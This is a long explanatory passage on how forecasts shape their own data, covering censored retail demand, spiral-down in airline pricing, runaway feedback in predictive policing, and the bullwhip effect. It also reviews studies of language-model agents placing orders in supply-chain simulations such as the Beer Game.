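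*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis that restates the 2006 results, works through an extreme example. A plane has 60 seats, and exactly 50 people want to fly each time. Each would pay 400 but will pay 100 if a cheap seat is available. The airline starts by protecting all 60 seats, which is the best policy, and then applies Littlewood's rule to the full-fare demand it has observed on all past flights.

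| Flights | Seats protected | Full-fare sales | Cheap sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Revenue falls by 75%. Each stage lasts about four times as long as the one before, because with these fares a new, lower figure replaces the previous one only once it makes up three quarters of the airline's history. Using a long history slows the spiral but does not stop it.

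This airline observes every customer, so better counting of lost sales would not help. It goes wrong because it treats a choice that depends on its own policy as a fixed quantity. How the protection level changes also depends on the assumptions. If more than 60 people want to fly, the same procedure raises the level until everyone pays the full fare, and if exactly 60 do, the level stays where it started. In another version, the airline assumes that demand follows a bell curve, and the demand it observes is on average equal to the current protection level. The level then falls if the cheap fare is more than half the full fare and rises if it is less.

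A conference paper under the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), has a less extreme example with random arrivals. The plane has 100 seats, the cheap fare is 70% of the full fare, and a third of the customers are flexible. The best protection level is 95 seats, but the airline wrongly believes that no customers are flexible. If it keeps its original estimates, it will protect 70 seats, which is a moderate mistake. If it keeps updating its estimates from full-fare sales, the protection level will fall to its worst possible value.

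Losses can be modest. In Eijken's simulations, which used a different mix of customers and the same 70% fare, the worst of three forecasting methods lost about 7% of revenue, most of it within the first five flights. Cooper and colleagues had suggested a version of the seat rule that accounts for customers switching between fares. When Eijken tried it, the spiral became smaller but did not disappear.

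### When ample stock creates its own sales

Censoring makes demand look lower than it is. But stock can also raise recorded demand, if a full display, a prominent place on the page or faster delivery brings in buyers. The records then confirm a high forecast, as they confirmed a low one at the salad shop.

In the heater example, stocking 20 more heaters brought in 6 more buyers, or 0.3 for each extra heater. Suppose weekly demand is 70 + 0.3 × stock, which gives 100 when the stock is 100, and the retailer always stocks a quarter more than it forecasts to avoid running out. Retraining settles at a forecast of 112 and a stock of 140. The retailer then sells 112 heaters a week, exactly as forecast, and never runs out, so a check for censored demand finds nothing wrong. But the extra 40 heaters in stock bring in only 12 sales, and the records don't show this because the retailer no longer tries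 a stock of 100.

Past data are a poor guide to how much shoppers respond to stock levels. Planners hold more stock when they expect more demand, so well-stocked weeks would have higher sales even if shoppers didn't respond to the stock. Censoring produces the same pattern, because a fuller shelf runs out less often and so loses fewer sales. A retailer can isolate shoppers' response by choosing at random between two stock levels, both so high that it almost never runs out. Any difference in average sales is then due to the stock itself.

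The two biases need opposite corrections, and a planner that corrects only one can make the other worse. If the retailer treats every sell-out as a sign of hidden demand, it raises its stock. If the fuller shelf then attracts new buyers, their purchases will look like evidence that the hidden demand already existed.

### Estimating the demand that the records miss

The best-known statistical correction for censored demand is the Tobit model, which treats sales on sold-out days as a lower limit on demand. If the shop sold 85 boxes and had some left over, demand was 85, but if it sold all 100, demand was 100 or more. The model assumes a shape for the distribution of demand, usually a bell curve, and finds the curve of that shape that makes the whole record most probable. The days with leftovers determine most of the curve's lower part, and the assumed shape determines the part above the stock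 level.

Pedregal and Trapero tested two versions against ordinary smoothing. One used daily sales, and the other also used hourly sales, which show how fast boxes were selling before they ran out. The table gives totals for the simulated year.

| | Ordinary smoothing | Tobit, daily data | Tobit, hourly data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target: enough stock on 80% of days** | | | |
| Share achieved | 50.9% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
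| Lost sales | 3,522 | 639 | 393 |
| Excess stock | 1,596 | 2,914 | 2,322 |
| **Target: enough stock on 99% of days** | | | |
| Share achieved | 97.4% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Lost sales | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| Excess stock | 7,226 | 7,404 | 5,733 |

The correction matters most at lower targets, because a shop that aims for 99% seldom runs out, so its sales records already capture most of the demand. At 80%, the daily version cuts lost sales by more than four fifths, but it nearly doubles excess stock and still falls short of the target. Pedregal and Trapero used simulated demand and say the method still needs tests on real company data.

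A Tobit model also requires stock levels, which many retailers don't record reliably. These retailers can impute the missing demand by replacing suspicious sales figures with estimates. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write stocking rules, does this for sales records that lack reliable daily stock levels. It flags a day as possibly censored if nothing sold despite recent sales or a promotion, or if sales were unusually low for that period. It then raises the demand figure and keeps the original sales, the flag and the size of the adjustment, so that an auditor can undo the change.

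This kind of imputation depends on an estimate of normal sales. If the shop has been understocking for months, that estimate will be too low, and a day when it sells out at 80 won't look unusual. Days when demand really was low can also be flagged, which pushes the demand estimate up. A retailer with other evidence of customer interest can do better. Amazon, for example, uses page views to correct for lost sales.

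The Kaplan–Meier estimator, best known from medical studies that some patients leave early, doesn't assume a bell curve. For example, a shop sells 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 units on five days, and sells out on the days with 30 and 70. Each day starts with a weight of 1/5. Demand on the day with 30 sales was higher than 30, so the estimator splits that day's weight equally among the three days with higher sales, giving them 4/15 each. It then moves the weight of the day with 70 sales to the day with 90, which ends up with 8/15. To cover demand on half of all days, the shop would stock 50 if it treated sales as demand, but 90 if it used the new weights.

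All these methods become harder to use when demand on one day affects demand on the next. Gundem and Qi (2025), in *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy*, give the example of a grocer that discounts roast chickens on a busy weekend and sells out early. The grocer doesn't learn how many people wanted one, a number that would also have been its best clue to Monday's demand. After several sold-out days in a row, the planner has to estimate demand from the last day with a complete record of it.

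### What a few fully stocked days are worth

An estimator can recover demand above the highest stock level the shop has tried only by making assumptions about it. The direct remedy is exploration, which here means occasionally overstocking to see how much customers would buy. For the salad shop stuck at 80 boxes, a trial day with 120 would leave 20 unsold on average, which is no more than the number of customers it turns away on an average day.

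Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated exactly how much such trials are worth in the newsvendor problem. They measure a stocking rule by its regret, the expected extra cost compared with the best stock level for the true distribution of demand. They then find the worst regret over every distribution between zero and a known maximum. They proved that, for a broad class of rules, this search only has to consider the probabilities that demand falls below each past stock level and the probabilities that it falls in the gaps between those levels. The size of the calculation therefore depends on how many different stock levels the shop has used, regardless of how many days of sales it has recorded.

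Treating sales as demand does badly by this measure, and more data can make it worse. When a shop normally stocks 70% of the highest possible demand, a few trial days with fully observed demand give a useful estimate, but the accumulating capped sales figures gradually outweigh those days. In the long run, the shop's worst-case regret is the same whether or not it ran the trials.

The Kaplan–Meier rule makes much better use of trials. Without them, its worst-case regret stops improving after a few tens of observations, because distributions that differ only above the cap produce the same capped data. Kumar and Mouchtaki replaced some of 50 capped observations with fully observed ones. To express their results in dollars, suppose demand never exceeds 1,000 boxes a day and the costs of one missed sale and one unsold box add up to $5.

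| Fully observed days out of 50 | Worst-case regret | Extra cost per day in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | $215 |
| 1 | 0.033 | $165 |
| 2 | 0.026 | $130 |
| 5 | 0.017 | $85 |

In another comparison, a shop that stocked 70% of maximum demand on 95 days and the full maximum on 5 had about the same guarantee as one that stocked 90% on all 100 days. The five larger orders therefore improved the guarantee about as much as raising stock by nearly 30% every day. Kumar and Mouchtaki also designed a rule that lowers the worst-case regret further. When the shop observes demand in full on five of 50 days, this regret is within 5.3% of the best that any rule could guarantee with full observations on all 50.

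Deliberate overstocking appears less valuable in research on planners that keep adjusting their orders. Lugosi, Markakis and Neu (2017), in *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data*, review work showing that a far-sighted planner should order somewhat more than a short-sighted one in order to learn about demand, which is called "information stalking". One study they review found that the benefit was small and that censoring cost about ten times as much as short-sightedness. If so, a retailer would gain more from measuring its lost sales than from planning better experiments. Lugosi and colleagues also prove that both costs have a negligible effect on how fast regret grows over time if the planner chooses its orders with a suitable random rule.

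The two sets of results are consistent because the random rule keeps trying different stock levels, so it in effect explores. Kumar and Mouchtaki's shop has only what its past orders happened to reveal about demand. A planner that always follows its own best forecast is in the same position as that shop, and a few trials would help it a lot. Both analyses assume that stock levels don't affect demand. If a full shelf attracts buyers, a trial day with a full shelf will lead the shop to overestimate what it would sell with less stock.

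Censored records can still be good enough for choosing a stock level even when the planner can't use them to work out what that choice will cost. Suppose a shop always stocks 110 boxes, and demand is 80, 100 or 120 with equal chance. If the top figure were 200 instead of 120, the shop's records would be identical. When a missed sale and an unsold box cost the same, the best stock is 100 in either case, so the shop can find it from its records. But with that stock, on about one day in three it would turn away 20 customers in the first case and 100 in the second, and it can't tell from its records which case it is in. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (Qin, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2026) proves a general version of this for stock that carries over between periods. It also shows that the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the share of records that are usable. If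 only a tenth of past orders were large enough to reach the relevant stock levels, the retailer needs ten times as many records.

Their guarantee requires that past stock levels did not depend on earlier demand in the same data, and Kumar and Mouchtaki also treat past levels as fixed. The salad shop does not meet this condition because it sets each stock level from earlier sales. The most precise results on censored data therefore apply to shops that set stock levels in advance, and may not hold for a planner that has been retraining on its own sales.

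### Patrols that find crime where they go

A police force that sends patrols to places where it has found crime before has the same gap in its records. The gap is harder for the police to notice than for the shop, because an empty shelf is at least a sign of unrecorded demand, while crime on an unpatrolled street leaves no trace. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with an urn model from probability theory. In the model, a force has one officer and two districts, A and B.

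1. An urn contains a red ball for every incident on record in district A and a black ball for every one in district B.
2. Each morning the force draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, the force adds a ball of the same colour.
4. The next morning's draw uses the new mixture.

The aim is to patrol each district in proportion to its crime. In the model, an officer who visits a district discovers crime at exactly its true rate, which is a generous assumption about the police. The model's patrols don't deter crime, so crime stays the same wherever the officer goes.

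If both districts have the same crime rate, the probability that the next ball added is red equals the current share of red balls, so nothing pulls the mixture back towards half and half. The share eventually settles at a random level, which follows a beta distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start, and the force never discovers that the crime rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split of patrols between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with three red balls and one black, district A receives 75% of patrols on average in the long run.

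**Unequal crime rates.** Suppose that an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls, the probability that the next ball added belongs to B is

11n_B / (10n_A + 11n_B).

With equal numbers of balls, the probability that the next ball belongs to B is 11/21, or 52.4%, which is B's fair share of patrols. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, that probability rises to 54.8%, because B now has both more crime and more patrols to find it. B's share tends to keep growing until B has every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 in the long run, however small the difference in crime.

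The drift toward B can be very slow, however. Ignoring random variation, the urn in this example would need about 1,500 times its starting number of balls before B got twice as many patrols as A. The drift is faster when the crime rates differ more. It is also faster when the force discards old records, because each new ball changes the mix more when the urn holds fewer old ones. Forecasting software often trains only on recent data.

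### Simulations with Oakland's records

Ensign and colleagues added this kind of forgetting to the urn by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They filled it with incident records from Oakland, California, and used estimates of drug use from public health data as the true crime rates. These records and estimates came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who had shown in 2016 that simulated patrols in Oakland kept returning to the same neighbourhoods. The new simulations first paired the two districts with the most recorded incidents, then paired the top one with a randomly chosen district that had few. The last column of the table is for an urn that gives equal weight to crimes officers discover and crimes residents report, and its values follow from Ensign and colleagues' formula.

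| Top district compared with | Share of patrols that would match drug use | Urn with discovered crime only | Urn with discovered and reported crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| Randomly chosen district | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

Reports from the public help because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. In the urn model, they remove most of the error, but this result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime. If one district's residents rarely call the police, their reports are also biased.

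They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes rather like earthquakes, so that each incident temporarily raises the forecast for its area. They ran it 300 times, for a simulated year each time, training it daily on the previous 180 days of incidents. The share of patrols it sent to each area varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level. Adding many reported crimes did not fix this.

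### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose changing only the data that enter the program. The more often the force patrols a district, the smaller the share of crimes discovered there it should add to the records. Suppose that A gets 90 patrols and B gets 10, and each patrol finds a crime 10% of the time. The force discovers 9 crimes in A and 1 in B. It then keeps each discovery in A with 10% probability, which is B's share of patrols, and each discovery in B with 90% probability, which is A's share. On average, 0.9 of a crime remains from each district, so the records correctly show that the two are equal.

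This throws away most of the data. A force could instead keep all of it and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 9/0.9 = 10 for A and 1/0.1 = 10 for B. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. But the estimate for B depends on a single crime, and it would have been zero if the patrol had found nothing. When the data include public reports, the force should correct only the crimes its officers discovered and count each report once.

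With the correction, the urn's patrol shares approached the true crime rates, and PredPol's fluctuated noisily around them. The method needs a record of how likely the force was to patrol each district, and every district must have some chance of a visit. If the force never patrols B, there is nothing to reweight. A force therefore has to keep sending some officers to places where the forecast is low, just as a shop sometimes has to order more than it expects to sell. This takes up patrol time in places where officers will often find less crime.

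### Evidence from the streets

The urn and PredPol results come from simulations, which show that the loop can occur but not how strong it is in any city. In the Oakland data, the top district had 609 recorded incidents, 87 times as many as the 7 in the randomly chosen district, but its estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. This gap fits the idea that police records reflect where officers have been. It is weaker evidence that forecasting software caused the difference, because the simulated software started from these records. People may also buy drugs in one district and use them in another, so surveys of drug use may not show where an officer would find dealing.

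The loop may also be weaker in practice. Burglary victims usually call the police, so forecasts of burglary can rely on reports far more than forecasts of drug crime can. If patrols deter crime, sending more of them to a district can lower its count, which makes the forecast self-defeating. Arrest counts depend on where police patrol, so to measure the loop in a real city, researchers would need a separate record of crime, such as a survey of victims, and some patrols sent to places chosen at random.

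British police are still testing or using AI to predict crime hotspots, according to SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI*. In the United States, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) calls predictive policing one of the most debated and most often misunderstood strategies.

Some current programs forecast which people to stop as well as which places to patrol. According to a September 2026 post in Techdirt's *predictive policing* series, the news site 404 Media found that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime. Police can search only the drivers they stop, so a unit that judged its forecasts by those searches would have no record of what it would have found on everyone else.

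## How orders swing along a chain of planners

A shop's planner learns from what shoppers buy. The wholesaler that supplies the shop often can't see those purchases, so its planner learns from the shop's orders, and the factory's planner learns from the wholesaler's orders. The shop's orders reflect its forecast as well as its sales, so when the shop changes its forecast, it changes the demand data of every company further up the chain.

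*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes what Procter & Gamble found when it studied orders for Pampers nappies. Babies used nappies at a steady rate, and shop sales varied only moderately. Distributors' orders varied more, and Procter & Gamble's orders to its own suppliers varied more still. The company named this growing variation the bullwhip effect. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), by the same researchers, treats it as a problem of bad data, because suppliers use orders as evidence of demand although orders can vary more than sales do.

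### Four causes, including phantom orders

Lee and colleagues argue that the effect appears even when every manager behaves rationally, and name four causes: forecast updating, order batching, price changes and shortage gaming.

Forecast updating amplifies swings in orders because planners base their stock targets on their forecasts. When sales rise, a shop raises its forecast and its stock target, so it orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra to reach the new target. The wholesaler sees only this larger order, so it raises its own forecast by more than the shop did and also orders extra stock.

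Companies also save up their orders, because each order costs money to process and a full lorry is cheaper per item than a half-empty one. A shop that sells 25 heaters a week but orders every four weeks will order 100 in one week and none in the next three. Discounts have a similar effect, since buyers stock up while the price is low and then stop ordering until they have used the surplus. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that this advance buying made up 80% of transactions between grocery manufacturers and distributors.

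Shortage gaming starts when a supplier rations goods in proportion to orders. Suppose it has 600 printers and two resellers need 500 each. If both order 500, each gets 300. If one orders 1,000 instead, it gets 400 and the other gets 200, so the other has a reason to order 1,000 as well. If both order 1,000, each gets 300 again, but the supplier's records show demand for 2,000 printers when the resellers need only 1,000.

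Hewlett-Packard had this problem with its LaserJet III printer. It couldn't meet demand and rationed the printer among its resellers. Orders surged, and managers couldn't tell which reflected real customers and which were phantom orders that resellers had placed to get a bigger share. When the company ended the rationing, many resellers cancelled their orders. According to Lee and colleagues, the leftover stock and unnecessary capacity cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars.

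A shortage causes the shop's sales records to understate demand and the supplier's order book to overstate it. A supplier that counts every unfilled order as a lost sale will therefore make its forecast worse.

### How much forecasting alone adds

The standard measure of the effect is the variance of a shop's orders divided by the variance of its customers' demand. A ratio above 1 means the orders swing more than the demand. The measure comes from *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), by Frank Chen, Zvi Drezner, Jennifer Ryan and David Simchi-Levi, which applies it to a shop that forecasts with a moving average.

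The formula's inputs are the lead time, L, and the number of past weeks, p, that the shop uses to calculate average weekly demand. An order that the shop places at the end of one week arrives at the start of the week L weeks later. Each week the shop multiplies the average by L to get its target stock, which includes goods on order, and then orders enough to reach the target. Demand in each week is independent of demand in the others.

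The order equals last week's demand plus any change in the target. The average changes because the newest week replaces the oldest, and the target changes by L times as much, which gives

order = (1 + L/p) × newest demand − (L/p) × demand in the week that dropped out.

The two demands are independent, so their variances add:

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

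With L = 4 and p = 8, the ratio is at least 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Suppose demand is normally 100 heaters a week and rises to 140 for one week. The average rises by 5 and the target by 20, so the shop orders 160. Eight weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 20, and the shop orders only 80. The wholesaler sees orders rise 60 above normal and later fall 20 below it, although the only change in demand was 40 extra heaters in one week.

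*The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, gives the derivation and its assumptions. The ratio is exactly 2.5 if the target is a plain multiple of the forecast, and higher if the shop also keeps re-estimating its safety stock. The model unrealistically lets the shop return surplus goods for free, but their simulations suggest this makes little difference. A shop that never changed its target would have a ratio of 1, because it would reorder what it sold, but it would be slow to notice a lasting change in demand.

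Two equally accurate forecasts can produce different swings in orders. If the shop switches to exponential smoothing, tuned to keep the variance of its forecast errors the same, the ratio rises from 2.5 to about 3.7. The shop therefore can't judge from forecast error alone how much trouble its planner causes the supplier.

Further up the chain the ratios compound. The table assumes a lead time of four weeks and an eight-week average at every company.

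| Company | Variance ratio if each company sees only the orders it receives | Variance ratio if every company sees shoppers' demand |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | at least 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Distributor | at least 15.6 | 8.5 |
| Factory | at least 39.1 | 13.0 |

Without shared data, each company multiplies the variance again. Chen and colleagues show that when companies share demand data, the formula still holds if L is the total of the lead times up to that point in the chain, which is 16 weeks for the factory. Sharing the data cuts the factory's ratio by two thirds but can't bring it down to 1, because every company still adjusts its target whenever the forecast changes.

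The swings in this model come from the way the planners connect. No company influences its own data, because shoppers ignore the shop's forecast and the shop ignores the wholesaler's. Each planner therefore easily meets the convergence condition for a single forecaster.

Orders swing more when delivery times are uncertain. Michna, Disney and Nielsen (2017), in *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect*, extend the formula to companies that forecast delivery times as well as demand. Suppose weekly demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, deliveries take four weeks on average with a standard deviation of one week, and the shop forecasts each by averaging its last eight observations. The ratio then rises from 2.5 to about 3.3. Michna and colleagues assume that orders don't affect delivery times, but they also cite models in which erratic orders create queues at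 the supplier, which lengthen delivery times and make the next orders more erratic.

### The Beer Game

Researchers have studied the bullwhip effect for decades with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from MIT. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. Keeping a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a customer a case costs $1. The players can't talk to each other, only the shop sees customers' demand, and deliveries take several weeks. In the classic version, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

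Human teams usually turn that single step into large swings in orders, mainly because they neglect the supply line, the beer they have ordered but not yet received. A player who is ten cases short and ignores the ten already on order will order ten more every week until the first delivery arrives. Other experimenters later removed all four of Lee and colleagues' causes from the game, and the bullwhip effect still appeared, so rational behaviour can't fully explain it.

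### Language models as players

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the players with language-model agents. Separate copies of one model ran the four companies. Each copy received a description of its company's stock, backlog and latest orders, and returned the number of cases to order. They ran each set-up 30 times and compared the costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

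Their main result is a cost reduction of up to 80%. In the 20-week game, the student teams' costs averaged $3,207. Agents using the small model Qwen-3 4B averaged $728 without help, and $652 with a budget cap and information about customer demand.

But a few very costly games raise the students' average. The median team spent $1,735, and measured against that team the best saving is 62%. GPT-5 mini without help averaged $2,142, a third less than the average team but more than the median one. The best student team spent $695.50. Long and colleagues also left out one team that spent $208,920, and including it would raise the student average to about $20,350.

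The models are old by the standards of late 2026. The three main ones, Qwen-3 4B, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 mini, came out between April and August 2025. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, did much worse, with average costs of $7,093 and $11,743. The paper is inconsistent about its best performer, which is Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B, an earlier model, in the detailed results for the 20-week game.

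In the longer 25-week game, each model's results varied across its 30 runs, even though all 30 had the same customer demand and instructions.

| Model, without help | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |

With Qwen-3 4B, the shop's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew over the weeks, because a slightly larger order in one week changed the stock, backlog and deliveries that the agents saw in later weeks. Long and colleagues call this growth in run-to-run differences "agent bullwhip".

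### Different orders from identical demand

An order can vary because demand varies or because the agent decides differently on the same facts. If D is the whole history of customers' demand in one game, Long and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity:

Var(order) = Var(average order given D) + Average(variance of the order given D).

The first term, the demand-driven part, measures how much the agent's average order varies across demand histories. The second, the decision-driven part, measures how much orders still vary when demand is the same. For example, suppose a quiet history and a busy one are equally likely. The factory brews 10 or 30 cases in the quiet one and 30 or 50 in the busy one, with equal chance in each case. The averages are 20 and 40, so the demand-driven variance is 100. The variance within each history, which is the decision-driven part, is also 100. The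 total is therefore 200, and perfect knowledge of demand would remove only half of it.

Long and colleagues held demand at four cases every week to isolate the swings caused by planners' decisions. Orders still varied widely between runs, especially at the distributor and factory. Their simplified model shows how small inconsistencies can grow this large. Its amplification per company is about 3.7, the same as in the exponential-smoothing example. If each of four companies adds random decision noise with a variance of 1, the factory's orders have a variance of at least 135, even though demand never changes.

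A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the swings between runs persisted. They conclude that the model's ordering policy overreacts to backlogs and neglects the supply line, so extra answers repeat the same mistakes. That explains the bad orders better than the differences between runs, since agents that applied a bad rule identically would produce 30 identical games. Some randomness must therefore remain after the vote. Two orders could be almost equally popular, for example, so that either could win even with 100 answers, and the chain would then amplify the difference.

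### Caps, shared data and training

A budget cap stops an overreacting agent from placing an enormous order. In the 20-week game, it reduced average cost by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 3% for Qwen-3 4B. In the 25-week game, Long and colleagues limited spending to twice the total customer demand. Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell by 22% and the cost of its worst run fell by 45%. The standard deviation fell from 26% to 12% of the average.

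They based that cap on the demand in the game, which a real company doesn't know in advance. A loose cap does little, and a tight one blocks justified orders when demand really jumps. Caps also limit the damage without changing the agent's reasoning, much like the approval limits companies set for human buyers.

Telling every agent the current week's customer demand reduced costs for all four models, by between 7% for Qwen-3 4B and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility brought GPT-4o mini's total reduction to 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. Data on inventories helped little and often increased the swings.

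Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found the opposite about sharing inventory data. They ran the Beer Game 32 times per set-up with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and told the agents that demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. The bullwhip effect appeared with all four models, and sharing stock and backlog data reduced the variance of orders for each one. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, the median variance fell from 18.7 to 11.1. The two studies used different models, instructions and demand, and Jiang and colleagues measured the variance of orders, while Long and colleagues mostly measured costs. A company can't assume from either study that its own agents will use inventory data well.

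Long and colleagues got their best results by training Qwen-3 4B on simulated games with reinforcement learning. The procedure runs a group of games, compares their costs, and makes the decisions from the cheaper games more likely. All four companies shared one model, which learned from all their experience. The average cost in the 25-week game fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of the worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. When each company instead trained a separate model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

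Long and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from the costs of the whole chain. But they report that the best version of shared training scored each decision by the later costs of the company that made it, as the separate training did. Pooling the companies' experience in one model therefore seems to have mattered more than whose costs were counted. Independent companies would find this pooling hard, because they would have to train on each other's records.

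### A factory fire and a typhoon warning

Two studies from November 2026 tested newer models on disruptions. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. Customers who find no stock leave instead of waiting. The software blocks orders that exceed 60 units or cost more than the company has in cash. In half the games, a fire destroys the supplier's stock in period 5 and stops its production for three periods.

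Amar tested three small models, each in six games, and compared them with two fixed rules. The pass-through rule orders exactly what the customer ordered, and the textbook rule restocks to a target that follows a smoothed forecast. The table gives the variance of each company's orders divided by the variance of customers' demand.

| Who places the orders | Retailer, no fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, with fire |
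|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through rule | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Textbook rule | 5.8 | 40.9 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 85.4 |

Much of the amplification came from batching. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although the game has no per-order fee that would justify batching. The 60-unit limit, five times average demand, was too loose to prevent the swings.

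The figures for individual models are unreliable. In the first round, some requests to DeepSeek and Luna failed, and the software recorded each failure as a decision to order nothing, which made the agents look more erratic than they were. Amar fixed this and ran the games again. No requests failed in either round of Luna's games with the fire, so those rounds differed only because of the model's own randomness. Yet in one pair of games with identical demand, the supplier's ratio was 8 in the first round and 134 in the second. Amar concludes that three demand patterns are far too few to show how a given model responds to a disruption.

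Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, studied a forecast that the agents could read. An overseas factory ships through a port to an importer, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15 the estimate changes to 70% or 30%, and in half the cases the port closes from day 17 to day 19. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer must order on day 11 or 12 to receive extra stock before the closure.

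A three-day closure deprives the importer of about 12 units of supply, so a 50% risk means an expected loss of 6. In simulations with a fixed restocking rule, the best response was for the importer to raise its stock target by half the expected loss and for the other companies to do nothing. This reduced the chain's expected cost by about 1%. If all four companies raised their targets by the full expected loss, the cost rose by nearly 10%, because the retailer and wholesaler drained the importer's stock before the port closed.

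Joo and colleagues gave the same warnings to four recent models on ten demand patterns. The extra orders in the table cover the whole chain from day 11 to day 15, when the risk rises to 70%.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered after the warnings | Change in expected cost due to the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rule | 593 | 7 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 13 | +17 |
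| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 26 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 47 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33 | +169 |

The warnings raised the average cost of every language-model chain. The increase was statistically clear only for Opus and Sonnet, whose costs rose on all ten demand patterns. For Terra and Sol, the increase could be due to chance. False alarms caused between 44% and 90% of the loss, but even when the port did close, the warnings didn't save any of the chains money on average.

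Sonnet lost the most although Opus ordered more, so the size of the reaction doesn't explain the difference. Sonnet's agents largely ignored their supply lines, as human players do, and placed most of their extra orders too late for the goods to arrive before the port closed. They also ordered more while the port was shut. On the path where the risk rose to 70% and the port closed, the wholesaler's orders emptied the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled. Joo and colleagues liken this to shortage gaming, although no supplier had rationed anything. The forecast of a shortage was enough to start the competition for stock, and it made the importer's shortage worse.

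An earlier simulation of drug shortages, *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. Language-model agents play drug makers, a group of hospital buyers, and a regulator that issues alerts, while patients' needs stay constant. Alerts issued before a shortage was certain led the buyers to stockpile more and resolved shortages less well than alerts issued once it was certain.

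The November studies had different results under ordinary conditions. Amar's agents amplified swings in demand at every company, but in Joo and colleagues' study, orders in normal weather varied less than demand throughout the chain. Joo and colleagues used larger models, told the agents how demand was distributed, and showed them their supply lines, any of which might explain the difference. Even with steady orders, the Sonnet chain cost 77% more than the fixed rule in normal weather, mainly because it held too much stock. Both studies set the models to low reasoning effort, so neither shows the best the models can do.

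### Good averages and rare disasters

Thirty games are enough to compare average costs but not to rule out rare disasters. If one game in 100 goes badly wrong, there is a 74% chance that a test of 30 games won't include one. Even if none of the 30 fails, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. Suppose an agent saves a company $1,000 in each of 99 games but costs it an extra $100,000 in the hundredth. The agent would probably pass a 30-game test, even though it leaves the company $1,000 worse off over the 100 games.

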